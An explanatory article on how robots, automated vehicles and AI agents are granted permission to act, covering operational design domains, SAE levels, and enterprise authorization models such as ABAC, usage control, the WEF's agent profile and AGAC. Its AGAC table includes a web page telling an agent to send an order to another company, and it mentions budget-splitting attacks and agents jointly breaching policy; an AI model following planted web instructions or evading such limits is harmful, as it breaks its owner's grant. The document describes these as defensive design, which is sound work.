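# Permission to act for robots and autonomous vehicles: operational design domains, supervision, and what can be borrowed from enterprise authorization

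## What does it mean to say that a machine is permitted to act?

For a robot or an automated vehicle, permission to act is the right to take a given action in a given place under stated conditions, granted by a person or body with the authority to grant it. Two engineering traditions have dealt with this, mostly separately. Since the 1960s, computer systems have recorded who may open, change or delete what, and since 2025 companies have been extending those records to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. Builders of robots and vehicles instead restrict the conditions in which a machine runs, draw boundaries on its map, fit it with safety functions, put a person in charge of it and apply to a public authority for a permit.

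### Four questions at a closed gate

A sidewalk delivery robot carrying a customer's dinner might arrive at the closed gate of the customer's housing complex. The gate has a spring but no lock, and the robot is heavy enough to push it open.

In this case, the robot is capable of passing. That capability depends on its mass, motor power, sensors and software, and anyone can test it by having the robot try.

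One question is whether a robot's makers designed it for the place where it is operating. They may have built and tested it for open sidewalks and never considered a gate that swings back, or a child standing behind one. Engineers of road vehicles call the conditions they design a system for its operational design domain (ODD), and the idea also applies to a machine on a sidewalk. A robot may well get through a gate nine times out of ten even if the gate is outside its ODD.

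A robot has authority to act if someone with the right to decide has allowed it. The robot's maker cannot grant this authority. The city decides whether the robot may use the sidewalk, and the owner of the complex decides whether it may enter the courtyard. The customer's order may count as an invitation, just as a resident can let in a visitor, unless the complex's rules prohibit robots.

Finally, what the robot's operators usually do, or practice, may differ from what the specification permits. This difference is the practice gap. Suppose remote operators have sent robots through this gate every evening for a month because customers dislike walking to the curb, but nobody ever decided that they should. To an outsider, a month of passages without incident can look like permission. The log proves that the robot can pass and that its operators let it, but it is no evidence that the owner agreed.

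The answers vary independently. An owner can permit a robot to open a gate that it is too light to move, and a maker can design a robot to open gates that no owner has given it permission to use. On the question of authority, Burk Chun, a co-founder of the delivery-robot company Serve Robotics, told Fortune (2025), "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do."

Public bodies can grant or restrict a robot's permission to operate. Chicago's City Council approved a pilot program in 2022 that let restaurants deliver food with small robots. Some robots later crashed into bus shelters, and Serve Robotics changed its software so that they slow down near them, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The council's permission to use the sidewalk had no effect on the robots' ability to avoid bus shelters. In *New regulations could be coming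 for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*, Cabrera (2026) reported that new rules there could set speed limits and restrict idling and where robots operate. If the county adopts them, a robot could lose its authority to operate on a given street with no change to its motors or code.

### How software decides who may do what

Authorization is the part of computer security concerned with whether a requested action may go ahead. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the classical form of the question: may this subject perform this operation on this object, under these conditions? The subject is whoever or whatever makes the request. The operation, or action, is what the subject asks to perform, and the object is the thing acted on. The conditions are any other circumstances that affect the decision, such as the time of day or the state of the network.

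Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) give a hospital example in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for the US standards institute NIST. A rule lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. The nurse is the subject, viewing is the operation and the folder of records is the object.

The oldest way to write such a rule down is a matrix with a row for every subject, a column for every object and the allowed operations in the cells. The matrix becomes unmanageable in a large organization. Role-based access control, which took shape in the 1990s, addresses this by grouping permissions by job function. An administrator gives permissions to a role and then assigns the role to people. In attribute-based access control, as Hu and colleagues define it, the system evaluates attributes of the subject,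 the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. A nurse who moves from cardiology to another department loses access to the heart records once somebody updates a single attribute, and a newly hired cardiology nurse gains access without any change to the rule. However, somebody has to keep all those attributes correct.

At the gate, the three styles would look like this:

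- **Matrix:** robot 41 may open gate 7.
- **Role-based:** couriers may open the gates of the complex, and robot 41 is a courier.
- **Attribute-based:** a delivery robot with a current order for a resident may open the gate of that resident's building, at walking pace, between eight in the morning and ten at night.

Each permission that an authority issues under such a scheme is a grant, with a holder, a scope, conditions and an end. Two principles limit how large a grant should be. Least privilege means that a subject gets only the permissions its task needs. Attenuation means that a delegate can receive no more authority than the delegator has. If the owner lets a delivery company into the courtyard, the company can pass that right on to its robots, but it cannot add the parking garage. A machine's authority is always delegated. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a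 draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that no automated system generates its own authority, so every right it exercises must lead back to a person or institution that held it.

Least privilege is harder to apply when the subject makes its own plans. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that must draft a report. It can work from approved records on the local machine or send them to an outside analysis service. Both plans reach the goal, but only the second requires permission to disclose the records, so nobody can determine the least privilege until the agent has a plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise holds that the choice of plan affects the permissions required, and adds that systems must reassess authorization as the work proceeds. A robot's route also affects which permissions it needs, since going through the courtyard requires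 the owner's consent but going round to the street door does not.

A rule cannot stop an action without an enforcement point, the place where the system checks a requested action and allows or refuses it. An electronic lock that opens only for a valid credential is one example. The spring gate has no enforcement point, so any refusal would have to come from the robot's own software. Bucci and Lu warn that without such checks, a system's authority is no longer distinct from its capability, and the system acts to the limit of what it can do. They also want enforcement to deny by default, so that the system refuses an action if the network is down and the check cannot run.

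An owner may revoke a permission (withdraw it before its end) while a machine is using it. Bucci and Lu call this race between revocation and use unavoidable and ask that the rules specify in advance whether an action already under way may finish.

Permission to act is separate from the physical ability to act. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated an excavator of about 30 tonnes that receives its work orders through a language model. The operator approves a dumping site, the excavator sets off with a full bucket, and the operator then closes the site. The excavator is still physically able to dump its load there, but it is no longer authorized to do so.

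The researchers tested 40 such closures, at ten different moments in each of four digging jobs. When the software checked permission only at the start of the motion, up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil landed on the closed site. They then had the software recheck permission every hundredth of a second and, once it had lapsed, stop the arm along a computed path that kept the bucket curled. With this change, no soil fell on the site when the closure came before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres fell when it came during dumping.

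The team also tried simply freezing the arm. This spilled slightly less than the computed stop, 0.24 cubic metres at worst, but freezing in mid-swing pushed the swing motor to 102 percent of its nominal torque limit, against 74 percent for the computed stop. The results make the computed stop look somewhat better than it is, because the simulation paused the excavator while the software worked out how to stop it, and a real one would have kept moving. Even so, they show why revoking permission is harder here than in an office system. Refusing to open a file leaves the file as it was, whereas a swinging arm with a full bucket needs a further, carefully chosen movement before it can stop.

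### How engineers describe an automated vehicle

The common vocabulary for automated road vehicles comes from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. The taxonomy, published by SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human and the system divide the work of driving.

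| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
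| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important boundary between SAE levels is the one between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, a human remains the driver and must supervise, however much the car steers itself. Systems at both levels are commonly called driver assistance systems, though SAE uses that name only for level 1 and calls the two levels together "driver support". From level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

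The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as freeways in fair weather or a military base by daylight at up to 25 miles per hour. Fallback is what a person or the system does after a relevant failure or when the vehicle leaves the ODD. It often ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat must respond when the system asks for help. At level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without help, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights.

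These terms describe only how a system is designed. The manufacturer sets both the level and the ODD, and no public authority has to agree. SAE notes that the limits of an ODD may reflect business considerations, such as revenue potential, as well as technology. The taxonomy imposes no requirements and gives no approval, and its definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel. A car can therefore be within its ODD on a street where the city has banned it.

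SAE's levels of driving automation reflect the manufacturer's design intent, not how people use the car, and nobody can determine a vehicle's level by testing it. SAE gives the example of a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a vehicle with its level 3 system engaged. Under the standard, that person is still the "fallback-ready user," who is expected to take over when the system asks.

SAE also advises against the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers long used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to decide for themselves, but it was later applied to almost any automation. SAE holds that even the most advanced ADS obeys its users' commands and does not govern itself. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use SAE's taxonomy, J3016, and found that its terms do not match what those groups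 understand and need. They also found that a clearly better replacement is hard to propose, and J3016 remains the prevalent scheme.

### Why the two traditions now meet

For decades, authorization systems protected files and payments, and the people who wrote ODDs and safety functions had little reason to read about roles and attributes. That separation worked well enough, but developers are now connecting the two kinds of system. Wei and Xiong point to Gemini Robotics, which uses a large model trained on web data to control a robot, and to successors that act in the physical world on goals given in ordinary language. A robot that fetches parts or closes a valve now sends requests over a network, as any other software agent does, and granting a request leads to a physical effect.

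The same robot may have a software permission to order a spare part and a physical permission to drive across the workshop and collect it. Its owner would have good reason to want one record of both. Shariff (2026) claims in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that such a record is possible, and that a model of authority designed for enterprise software transfers "without modification" to robots, autonomous vehicles and industrial automation.

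## How do enterprise systems write down who or what may act?

Shariff's model is one of several attempts in 2026 to write down the authority of AI agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), published in May, contains a form for companies to fill in for each agent they deploy. In November, Wei and Xiong published a formal model that software could evaluate before every action. All three build on about sixty years of work on access control. Usage control, a model from the early 2000s, is the part of that work closest to running a physical machine.

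### From standing rights to continuing checks

An entry in an access matrix is a standing right. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that such a right exists whether or not anyone is using it and allows repeated access until somebody revokes it. Roles and attributes gave administrators better ways to record rights, but systems still usually checked a request only once, before access began.

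Park and Sandhu's alternative treats access as something that lasts. The decision to allow it rests on three kinds of requirement:

- **Authorizations** compare attributes of the subject and the object, as attribute-based access control does.
- **Obligations** are acts that somebody must perform, such as accepting a license.
- **Conditions** are facts about the surroundings or the system that do not depend on the subject or the object, such as the time of day.

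The system can test these before access starts or while it continues. Park and Sandhu call the repeated testing "continuity". They also allow for "mutability", which means that use can change the attributes that later decisions depend on. For example, buying an e-book reduces the customer's account balance, which may rule out the next purchase. A survey, *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), includes obligations that fall due after use. An example would be a duty to delete a copy within thirty days.

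Continuing checks are useful only if the system can end an access that is under way. *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023) describes a control system that keeps reading attributes in the environment and, when it finds a violation, sends the enforcement point a message that the session is over.

A physical machine often needs permission of this kind. Suppose a crane may lift only while the wind stays below a set speed. Wind speed is not an attribute of the crane or the load, and it can rise during a lift, so a check at the start is not enough. The simulated excavator that kept rechecking its permission is another example. However, Park and Sandhu wrote their model for digital resources.

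Delegation developed separately. OAuth, a web standard from 2012, lets a user give an application a token with a limited scope, such as permission to read a calendar, without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related identity standard with credentials for agents, so that a website can identify the person an agent is acting for.

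Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that the contents of an OAuth token stay fixed once a server has issued it, and that a chain of agents needs several tokens nested inside one another. They propose treating each delegation as a contract whose terms the system evaluates at every request. For example, a delegation might expire in ten seconds or hold only on secure hardware. They support the scheme with proofs and speed tests on large synthetic models, so it remains unclear how well it would work with a real company's permissions.

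### A profile for each deployment

The central document in the World Economic Forum's playbook, written with the consultancy Capgemini, is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so a company needs two if two departments use the same agent for different work. The ACAP adds what the organization has authorized a system to do to the kind of information developers already publish in model cards and agent cards, which describe what the system can do.

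A profile has seven sections. The last column of this table gives an example of each, for an invented agent that orders spare parts for a workshop.

| Section | What it records | Spare-parts agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and a named owner | Orders replacement parts but does not negotiate contracts |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | Uses the stock database and two suppliers' websites |
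| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints | May read stock levels, may order with approval, may not change bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing section C | The payment system rejects any order without an approval record |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests needed for release and for any wider authority | 200 test orders without a wrong part |
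| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Activity, failures and every material change | A log of orders, returns and software updates |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a new review | The workshop head and a risk officer sign, with a review every six months |

Section C defines the agent's authority by sorting actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The agent may take a permitted action on its own, but a conditional action only when a stated condition is met, such as a supervisor's approval. It may never take a prohibited action.

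The same section contains a register of consequential events, which are outputs with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar impact. For each event, the company records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate a problem. For placing an order in the workshop, the company might note that it can return most parts within two weeks and that the workshop head must approve the order first.

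The World Economic Forum warns that human reviewers who face too many approvals may start to defer to the agent, and it allows fixed rules in code to do some of the checking instead. It also requires a technical enforcement point for every boundary in section C. A company may not rely only on another AI system to guard a critical boundary, and before release it must test that it can pause the agent and revoke its access.

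An agent starts with narrow authority. The promotion gates in section E set out the evidence the company needs before widening it. For example, the workshop might decide that after three months without a wrong order, the agent may buy parts under $50 without asking. Even with that evidence, the responsible people must sign again before the agent's authority widens.

Some events trigger a new authorization before the next scheduled review. They include:

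- a change in the agent's scope, context, tools or authority
- an incident
- drift in the agent's behavior
- a change in its risk rating

The company may then tighten the agent's authority or expand it.

When one agent calls another, the second agent may do only what both are permitted to do. Suppose the spare-parts agent may read stock levels and place orders, while a maintenance-planning agent may read stock levels and book technicians. If the planning agent calls the spare-parts agent, the spare-parts agent may read stock levels for it but may not place an order. Without this rule, the planning agent could buy parts through the spare-parts agent, which has a company account.

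The intersection rule limits each agent's permissions but does not make the group's behavior predictable. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that agents can together breach a policy even when each follows its own rules. The profile is also written for people to read, though its publishers want it to become a format that software can enforce.

The World Economic Forum calls the ACAP an "early contribution" to standardization. It based the playbook on working groups, workshops and interviews. It lists faster deployment and lower risk among the intended outcomes, but gives no measurements from companies that have used the profile.

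### A record of the gap between policy and practice

A company can fill in a profile correctly and find it out of date after the next promotion. Shariff's Authority Resolution Framework addresses this problem. It starts from the observation that a company describes itself in at least five ways, which different teams maintain on different schedules. Shariff calls them domains:

- **Social:** formal roles, and the informal influence of the people who hold or once held them
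- **Business:** the vocabulary of the company, such as what counts as revenue
- **Process:** written procedures
- **Machine:** code and software permissions
- **Real-world:** the outside facts that the company has to track but does not fully control

Shariff argues that a company can safely delegate authority to an agent only if these descriptions agree. The proposed record, called an authority relation, has six elements. Shariff illustrates them with a consumer-goods company operating in several countries. A country manager may approve discounts of up to 10 percent of list price. Larger discounts need approval from the regional commercial director, and those above 25 percent also need approval from the finance department.

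For a discount of 15 percent, the authority relation would read:

| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | The regional commercial director, as a role |
| Action | Approve |
| Object | A request for a discount above 10 percent |
| Domain-context | The markets that the director covers |
| Justification-chain | The dated pricing policy from which the authority derives |
| DNA-coefficient | A score for the difference between this record and who decides in practice |

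Most of this record has precedents. Shariff cites earlier research on organizational policies that uses a very similar example, in which a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. The new element is the DNA-coefficient, named for the idea that every organization has its own partly undocumented pattern of who decides. Shariff proposes estimating the coefficient from decision logs, communication patterns and interviews.

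The discount example shows how the five domains can become inconsistent with each other. In the social domain, the director is new, and sales teams still take difficult cases to the predecessor, whom they trust. In the process domain, the procedure requires staff to log a request before anyone approves it, but they settle urgent deals by telephone and fill in the log afterwards.

In the business domain, sales calculates discounts from the list price, and finance calculates them from the invoice price after standard terms. Suppose a product has a list price of €100 and an invoice price of €90. Sales counts a further reduction of €9.50 as a 9.5 percent discount, which the country manager can approve. Finance counts it as about 10.6 percent, which needs the regional director's approval.

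In the machine domain, the sales software may still list the predecessor as approver and block the new director. An agent that relied on the software's permissions would repeat the error and have no way to notice it. The real-world effect of the discount on profit may not appear for months, because margin reports lag behind sales.

Shariff also sketches the record in a machine-readable format. The discount request links to the matching workflow step, software permission and profit figure, so a program can check that each exists and is current. The DNA-coefficient is valid only once a business, a technical and a governance representative have each affirmed it.

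The sample record in the sketch stores the 10 percent threshold but has no place for the finance department's signature above 25 percent, and Shariff concedes that the model does not yet capture obligations with several steps. Shariff also supplies a query that an agent could use to look up its authority, and says it excludes records that don't have all three affirmations. As printed, the query excludes a record whose affirmation is empty text but lets through a record with no affirmation at all. This is easy to fix, but a trial on real records would probably have exposed it.

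No such trial has taken place, though Shariff reports that a pilot is planned. Shariff invented the discount example as an illustration. The example makes it plausible that written and actual authority differ, but it is not evidence that a company can measure the difference reliably, or that an agent with access to the score would make fewer mistakes.

### A test before every action

Wei and Xiong's agentic access control model (AGAC) concerns the moment when an agent tries to act. It describes authority in terms of effects, each consisting of an action and a resource, plus a recipient and an amount where they apply. Disclosing a particular summary to Alice is therefore a different effect from disclosing it to Bob. Most software permissions instead name a tool, such as "may send mail", without specifying which mail the agent may send or to whom.

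A grant in AGAC names its issuer, its holder and the task. It lists the effects it allows, the obligations to be met first and the information sources that may settle open details. It also has a version number and validity conditions, such as an expiry time or a budget. The issuer must create the grant before the agent starts work.

The enforcement point also checks what a requested action could do, using an effect contract, which is a signed list of every effect that a call to a service could have. Wei and Xiong take this idea from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. The list may include effects that a particular call won't have, but it must not omit any that a call could have. If a mail service certifies only that a call could send mail to anyone, the enforcement point refuses the call under a grant that allows mail only to Alice, even if the message is for Alice.

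The complete test is a conjunction, so the agent may proceed only if every part holds:

Permit(π, γ, σ) ⇔ Ê(π) ⊆ C, and κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in π, and obligations met and data flows allowed, and reserve-and-check on σ

Here π is the agent's plan, γ is the grant and σ is the current state, including money already committed. C is the set of effects the grant allows. Ê(π) is the estimated set of effects of the whole plan, and κ(c) is the effect contract of a single call. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

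Suppose the workshop head gives the spare-parts agent the following grant:

- **Task:** replace a worn belt on robot 3.
- **Effects:** read the supplier's catalog, give the supplier the workshop's address, and spend up to $50 with that supplier.
- **Obligation:** a technician has confirmed the part number.
- **Validity:** 24 hours, with a total budget of $50.

The agent finds a belt for $42. Its plan has two calls, one to read the catalog and one to place the order. According to the effect contracts, these calls would read the catalog, disclose the address to the supplier and spend $42, all of which the grant allows. The technician has confirmed the part number, and the address goes only to the supplier. A shared ledger then reserves $42, leaving $8. The plan passes every part of the test, so the order goes through.

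Other requests under the same grant would fail:

| Request | Part of the test that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order a $12 pulley as well | Reserve-and-check | $42 + $12 = $54, which exceeds the budget |
| Send the order to another company because a web page says to | Plan and call | The grant allows disclosure only to the supplier |
| Order the belt before the technician has replied | Obligations | Nobody has confirmed the part number |
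| Order after the supplier's new software starts sharing addresses with an advertiser | Call | The new effect contract includes disclosure to the advertiser |

The test needs a ledger to track total spending. In the pulley example, orders for $12 and $42 are each within the $50 limit, so both pass a check that looks at one effect at a time, even though they total $54. The ledger checks the remaining budget and reserves the money in a single step, so two orders placed at the same moment cannot together exceed the limit. If the supplier's website times out, the agent repeats the order with the same identifying key, and a supplier that supports such keys counts it once. If nobody can establish whether an order went through, the ledger treats the money as spent.

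Someone can get around a budget for one task by splitting a purchase into many tasks, each with its own grant. Wei and Xiong therefore add an overall budget for the person or organization behind the tasks. In their proposed test, an attacker splits a purchase into $5 tasks against an overall budget of $50, and the system should refuse the eleventh task.

If the workshop head revokes the grant, its version number rises, and the ledger rejects new reservations under the old version. An order the agent has already submitted may still be completed, fail or be cancelled, and revoking the grant does not erase the address from the supplier's records.

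### Why delegation cannot add authority

AGAC applies the attenuation rule to every part of a grant, not only to the effects it allows. A delegate's grant must also keep all the original obligations and restrictions, and its validity conditions must be at least as strict as the original's. It may add further obligations and restrictions.

Wei and Xiong prove that no chain of delegations can add authority under these rules. Each grant stays within the one above it, so the last grant in a chain of any length stays within the original. Enforcement points check every call against the grant the agent presents, so they block any effect outside the original grant. The proof assumes that an enforcement point verifies every step.

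The theorem limits the kinds of effect delegates can produce, but not the total. If the spare-parts agent lets two delegates each spend up to $50, neither exceeds the original grant, yet together they could spend $100. The shared ledger prevents this by making both delegates draw on one budget.

A different problem arises when one agent can combine several grants. Suppose one grant lets it read customer addresses for a mailing-list cleanup, and another lets it send files to an outside printer. Each is harmless alone, but together they might let the agent send the addresses to the printer. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) deals with this by requiring the system to attribute each action to exactly one live grant, which must cover all of the action's effects.

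Of these ideas, attenuation has the most practical evidence. Wei and Xiong cite a report on cA2A, a separate system for passing authority between agents, whose developers checked 5,400 generated delegation chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per step. This suggests the check is fast enough for office software, but the test covers only one part of AGAC.

Wei and Xiong have specified the whole model but not yet measured it in deployment. They mapped 55 recent systems onto it and found that none covers the grant, the plan, delegation, data flow and state together. Their proofs depend on conditions, two of which are hard to meet.

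Effect contracts must be accurate. If a supplier forwards addresses without declaring it in its contract, the enforcement point will approve a disclosure that the grant forbids. For services that outsiders cannot inspect, Wei and Xiong expect people to assemble contracts from documentation, code analysis and observed behavior, which may miss some effects.

The other condition is that every effect must pass through an enforcement point, and current practice is far from this. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. About 41 percent offered tools with no authentication, so they could not identify who was making a request. The researchers tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

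### Authority that depends on tested conditions

In AGAC, a grant ends when it expires or when somebody revokes it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) extends continuing checks so that authority can also shrink when circumstances change. The owner sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Within that limit, the agent's current authority depends on evidence that it performs well, and the evidence counts only while conditions resemble those in which the agent was evaluated.

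Shajari gives the example of an agent that trades securities. Its owner has evaluated it under certain assumptions about market volatility and the quality of incoming data. A severe disruption then takes the market outside those assumptions. The agent, its credentials and the owner's policy haven't changed, but the evidence from the evaluation no longer applies. The system might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each order or restrict it to making recommendations.

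Shajari's scheme is closer to an operational design domain (ODD) than anything in the other models, because it ties a system to the conditions in which it has been tested. Unlike an ODD, the scheme also governs authority, so leaving those conditions can directly reduce what the agent may do.

The scheme also covers orders that are waiting when authority changes. Each version of the agent's authority has a number. If the agent's limit falls while an order approved under version 41 is still in the queue, the version becomes 42. The enforcement point then rejects the approval, and the order must be checked again in full.

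Shajari built the scheme and tested it in controlled scenarios, in which the software rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests cover only trading, and Shajari does not claim that they show the method works in other fields.

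## How is an operational design domain written?

Shajari's scheme for trading agents ties authority to the conditions in which an owner has tested a system. Engineers of automated vehicles have written down similar conditions for about a decade. The French transport ministry's *ODD description elements* (DGITM, 2022) traces today's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) to one the US Department of Transportation used in 2016.

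### From a definition to a list of attributes

In SAE International's definition of an ODD, the operating conditions may apply to a whole system or to one of its features. They may include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away. Its ODD covers only the port and the roads on that route, in daytime.

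SAE's definition leaves open which conditions an ODD must mention and how to write them down. The British standards body supplied a list in BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883. It keeps SAE's definition and adds a hierarchy of attributes, mainly for systems at levels 3 and 4. PAS 1883 contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which also sets requirements for the format of an ODD. BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

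The hierarchy has three branches at the top:

| Branch | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed place | Road type, lanes, surface, junctions, school zones, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light and connectivity | Wind, rain, fog, glare, satellite positioning, mobile network |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic density, pedestrians, animals, ambulances, the vehicle's own speed |

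Each branch divides further. Under scenery, for example, the road surface has a type (such as asphalt or gravel), a state of repair, and a condition (such as icy or flooded). Many attributes have units. BSI measures rain in millimetres per hour and suggests calling it light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Whoever writes the ODD must also state the period and area over which they measure rain, because it can vary within seconds and over tens of metres.

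Listing an attribute in an ODD also includes everything classified under it. A manufacturer that lists "rain" without qualification therefore includes cloudbursts of more than 100 millimetres per hour. A draft of the international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), requires a manufacturer whose system can handle only light rain to say so explicitly.

BSI shows two ways to write an ODD, as a checklist or as structured text. A checklist is easy to fill in but poorly suited to conditions that depend on other conditions. Structured text can include them, as in BSI's example, which allows motorways in general but forbids them in rain.

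BSI prints both a checklist and a text version of the ODD for a trial that the Capri project ran at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the text allows both without mentioning depth. A safety limit was lost between the two versions, so copying an ODD by hand from one format to another is evidently risky even for specialists. The text also allows rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour without giving a period or an area, and neither version contains a speed limit, although BSI's own rules call for all of these.

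### Formats that a computer can check

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, publishes a machine-readable format called OpenODD. It released version 1.0.0 in April 2025, which was still current a year later (ASAM, 2025). An engineer can write an OpenODD description in YAML, a simple text format of names and values, or in a spreadsheet, and software can convert between the two. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, a Volkswagen engineer described how the company is applying the format to the level 4 version of its ID Buzz van, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

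Even in a common format, an ODD's meaning can change when the language it is written in is updated. If a new version adds a kind of road under "urban roads", an old ODD that allows all urban roads would then cover it. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) therefore proposes tying every ODD to one version of the language and showing the user any change in meaning when someone moves it to another.

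Once an ODD is in a strict format, software can test situations against it. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD from YAML into logic and passes it to a solver, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. In the paper's example, a parking assistant needs a curved parking space longer than 12 metres, and it must not operate in a space on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane if the surface has puddles or snow. For a curved, snow-covered space of 13 metres on the shoulder, the solver finds that the conditions cannot all hold, so the situation is outside the ODD.

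The tool can also check an ODD alone for rules that contradict each other and leave no situation in which the system could run. Rafie and colleagues tested up to 5,000 situations against a small ODD and against one with 1,000 variables. The checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

### A worked example: a campus shuttle

Suppose a manufacturer builds a slow shuttle for a university campus. Its ODD could use five attributes: road type (r), speed in kilometres per hour (v), rain in millimetres per hour (p), light in lux (ℓ) and the presence of road works (w). A situation s is inside the ODD if it meets every part of this expression:

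ODD(s) ⇔ r ∈ {campus road, shared path} ∧ v ≤ 25 ∧ p ≤ 7.6 ∧ ℓ ≥ 10 ∧ ¬w ∧ (p ≥ 2.5 ⇒ v ≤ 15)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". The expression includes two types of road, excludes road works and limits the shuttle to 15 kilometres per hour in moderate rain.

| Situation | Road | Speed | Rain | Light | Road works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | Campus road | 20 | 1 | 5,000 | None | Inside |
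| Shower | Campus road | 20 | 4 | 3,000 | None | Outside |
| Open manhole | Campus road | 12 | 0 | 5,000 | Four cones around a manhole | Not settled |

In the drizzle, every part of the expression is true. In the shower, the rain is within the overall limit, but the shuttle is driving too fast for that much rain. Slowing to 15 brings it back inside its ODD, so a vehicle can sometimes correct a breach by changing its own behavior.

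The manhole is harder to classify. A technician has lifted the cover and put out four cones, but nobody is digging and the shuttle has room to pass. The ODD doesn't define road works, so it is unclear whether this counts. BSI's taxonomy would not help, because it lists road works as a temporary structure and cones as a type of road edge but defines neither.

The manufacturer could replace "no road works" with a measurable condition, such as at least three metres of clear road. That would settle the manhole case, but it would also allow a large excavation with a three-metre lane beside it, which the original wording was probably meant to exclude.

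A solver can hide this kind of doubt. If an engineer cannot classify the cones and leaves the road-works entry blank, an encoding like VeriODD's treats the value as free. The solver then finds a value that makes the expression true, namely "no road works", and returns the same result as for the drizzle. To detect the problem, the engineer also has to check whether the expression could be false. If it could be either true or false, the situation is undetermined.

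Another difficulty is how to treat attributes that the ODD never mentions. OpenODD offers a permissive default, which counts them as inside the ODD, and a restrictive default, which counts them as outside. Neither suits the shuttle's ODD as written. If a storm has passed but 20 centimetres of water cover the road, the permissive default leaves the shuttle inside its ODD, because the expression covers falling rain and not standing water. The restrictive default excludes the flood, but it also excludes pedestrians and dry asphalt, so the shuttle could never leave the depot. A usable restrictive ODD has to list many more than five attributes.

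### The design, the place and the moment

An ODD describes a design, and engineers use other terms for the real world. BSI (2023) defines the target operational domain as the set of real conditions that a system may meet where it is deployed. The current operational domain is the set of conditions it is meeting now. For the shuttle, the expression above is the ODD. The target operational domain is the whole campus throughout the year, including snow, moving days and the graduation parade. The current operational domain might be a campus road at 2:05 on a Tuesday afternoon, in a rain shower.

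People often confuse these terms. Even an EU-funded glossary, FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), lists the other two as synonyms of ODD. Engineers need separate terms so that they can compare the target domain with the ODD. If the target domain includes snow and the ODD does not, the shuttle will eventually leave its ODD, and the university should plan for that before it buys the vehicle. ISO's draft recommends making this comparison before deployment.

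Conditions can also fall briefly outside an ODD without much consequence. SAE International describes a level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the lines have faded, the system can follow its map and the car ahead. If the lines stay unclear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. SAE has the automated system determine when a change is serious enough for a fallback. ISO's draft lets a manufacturer write such tolerance into the ODD, for example by allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes.

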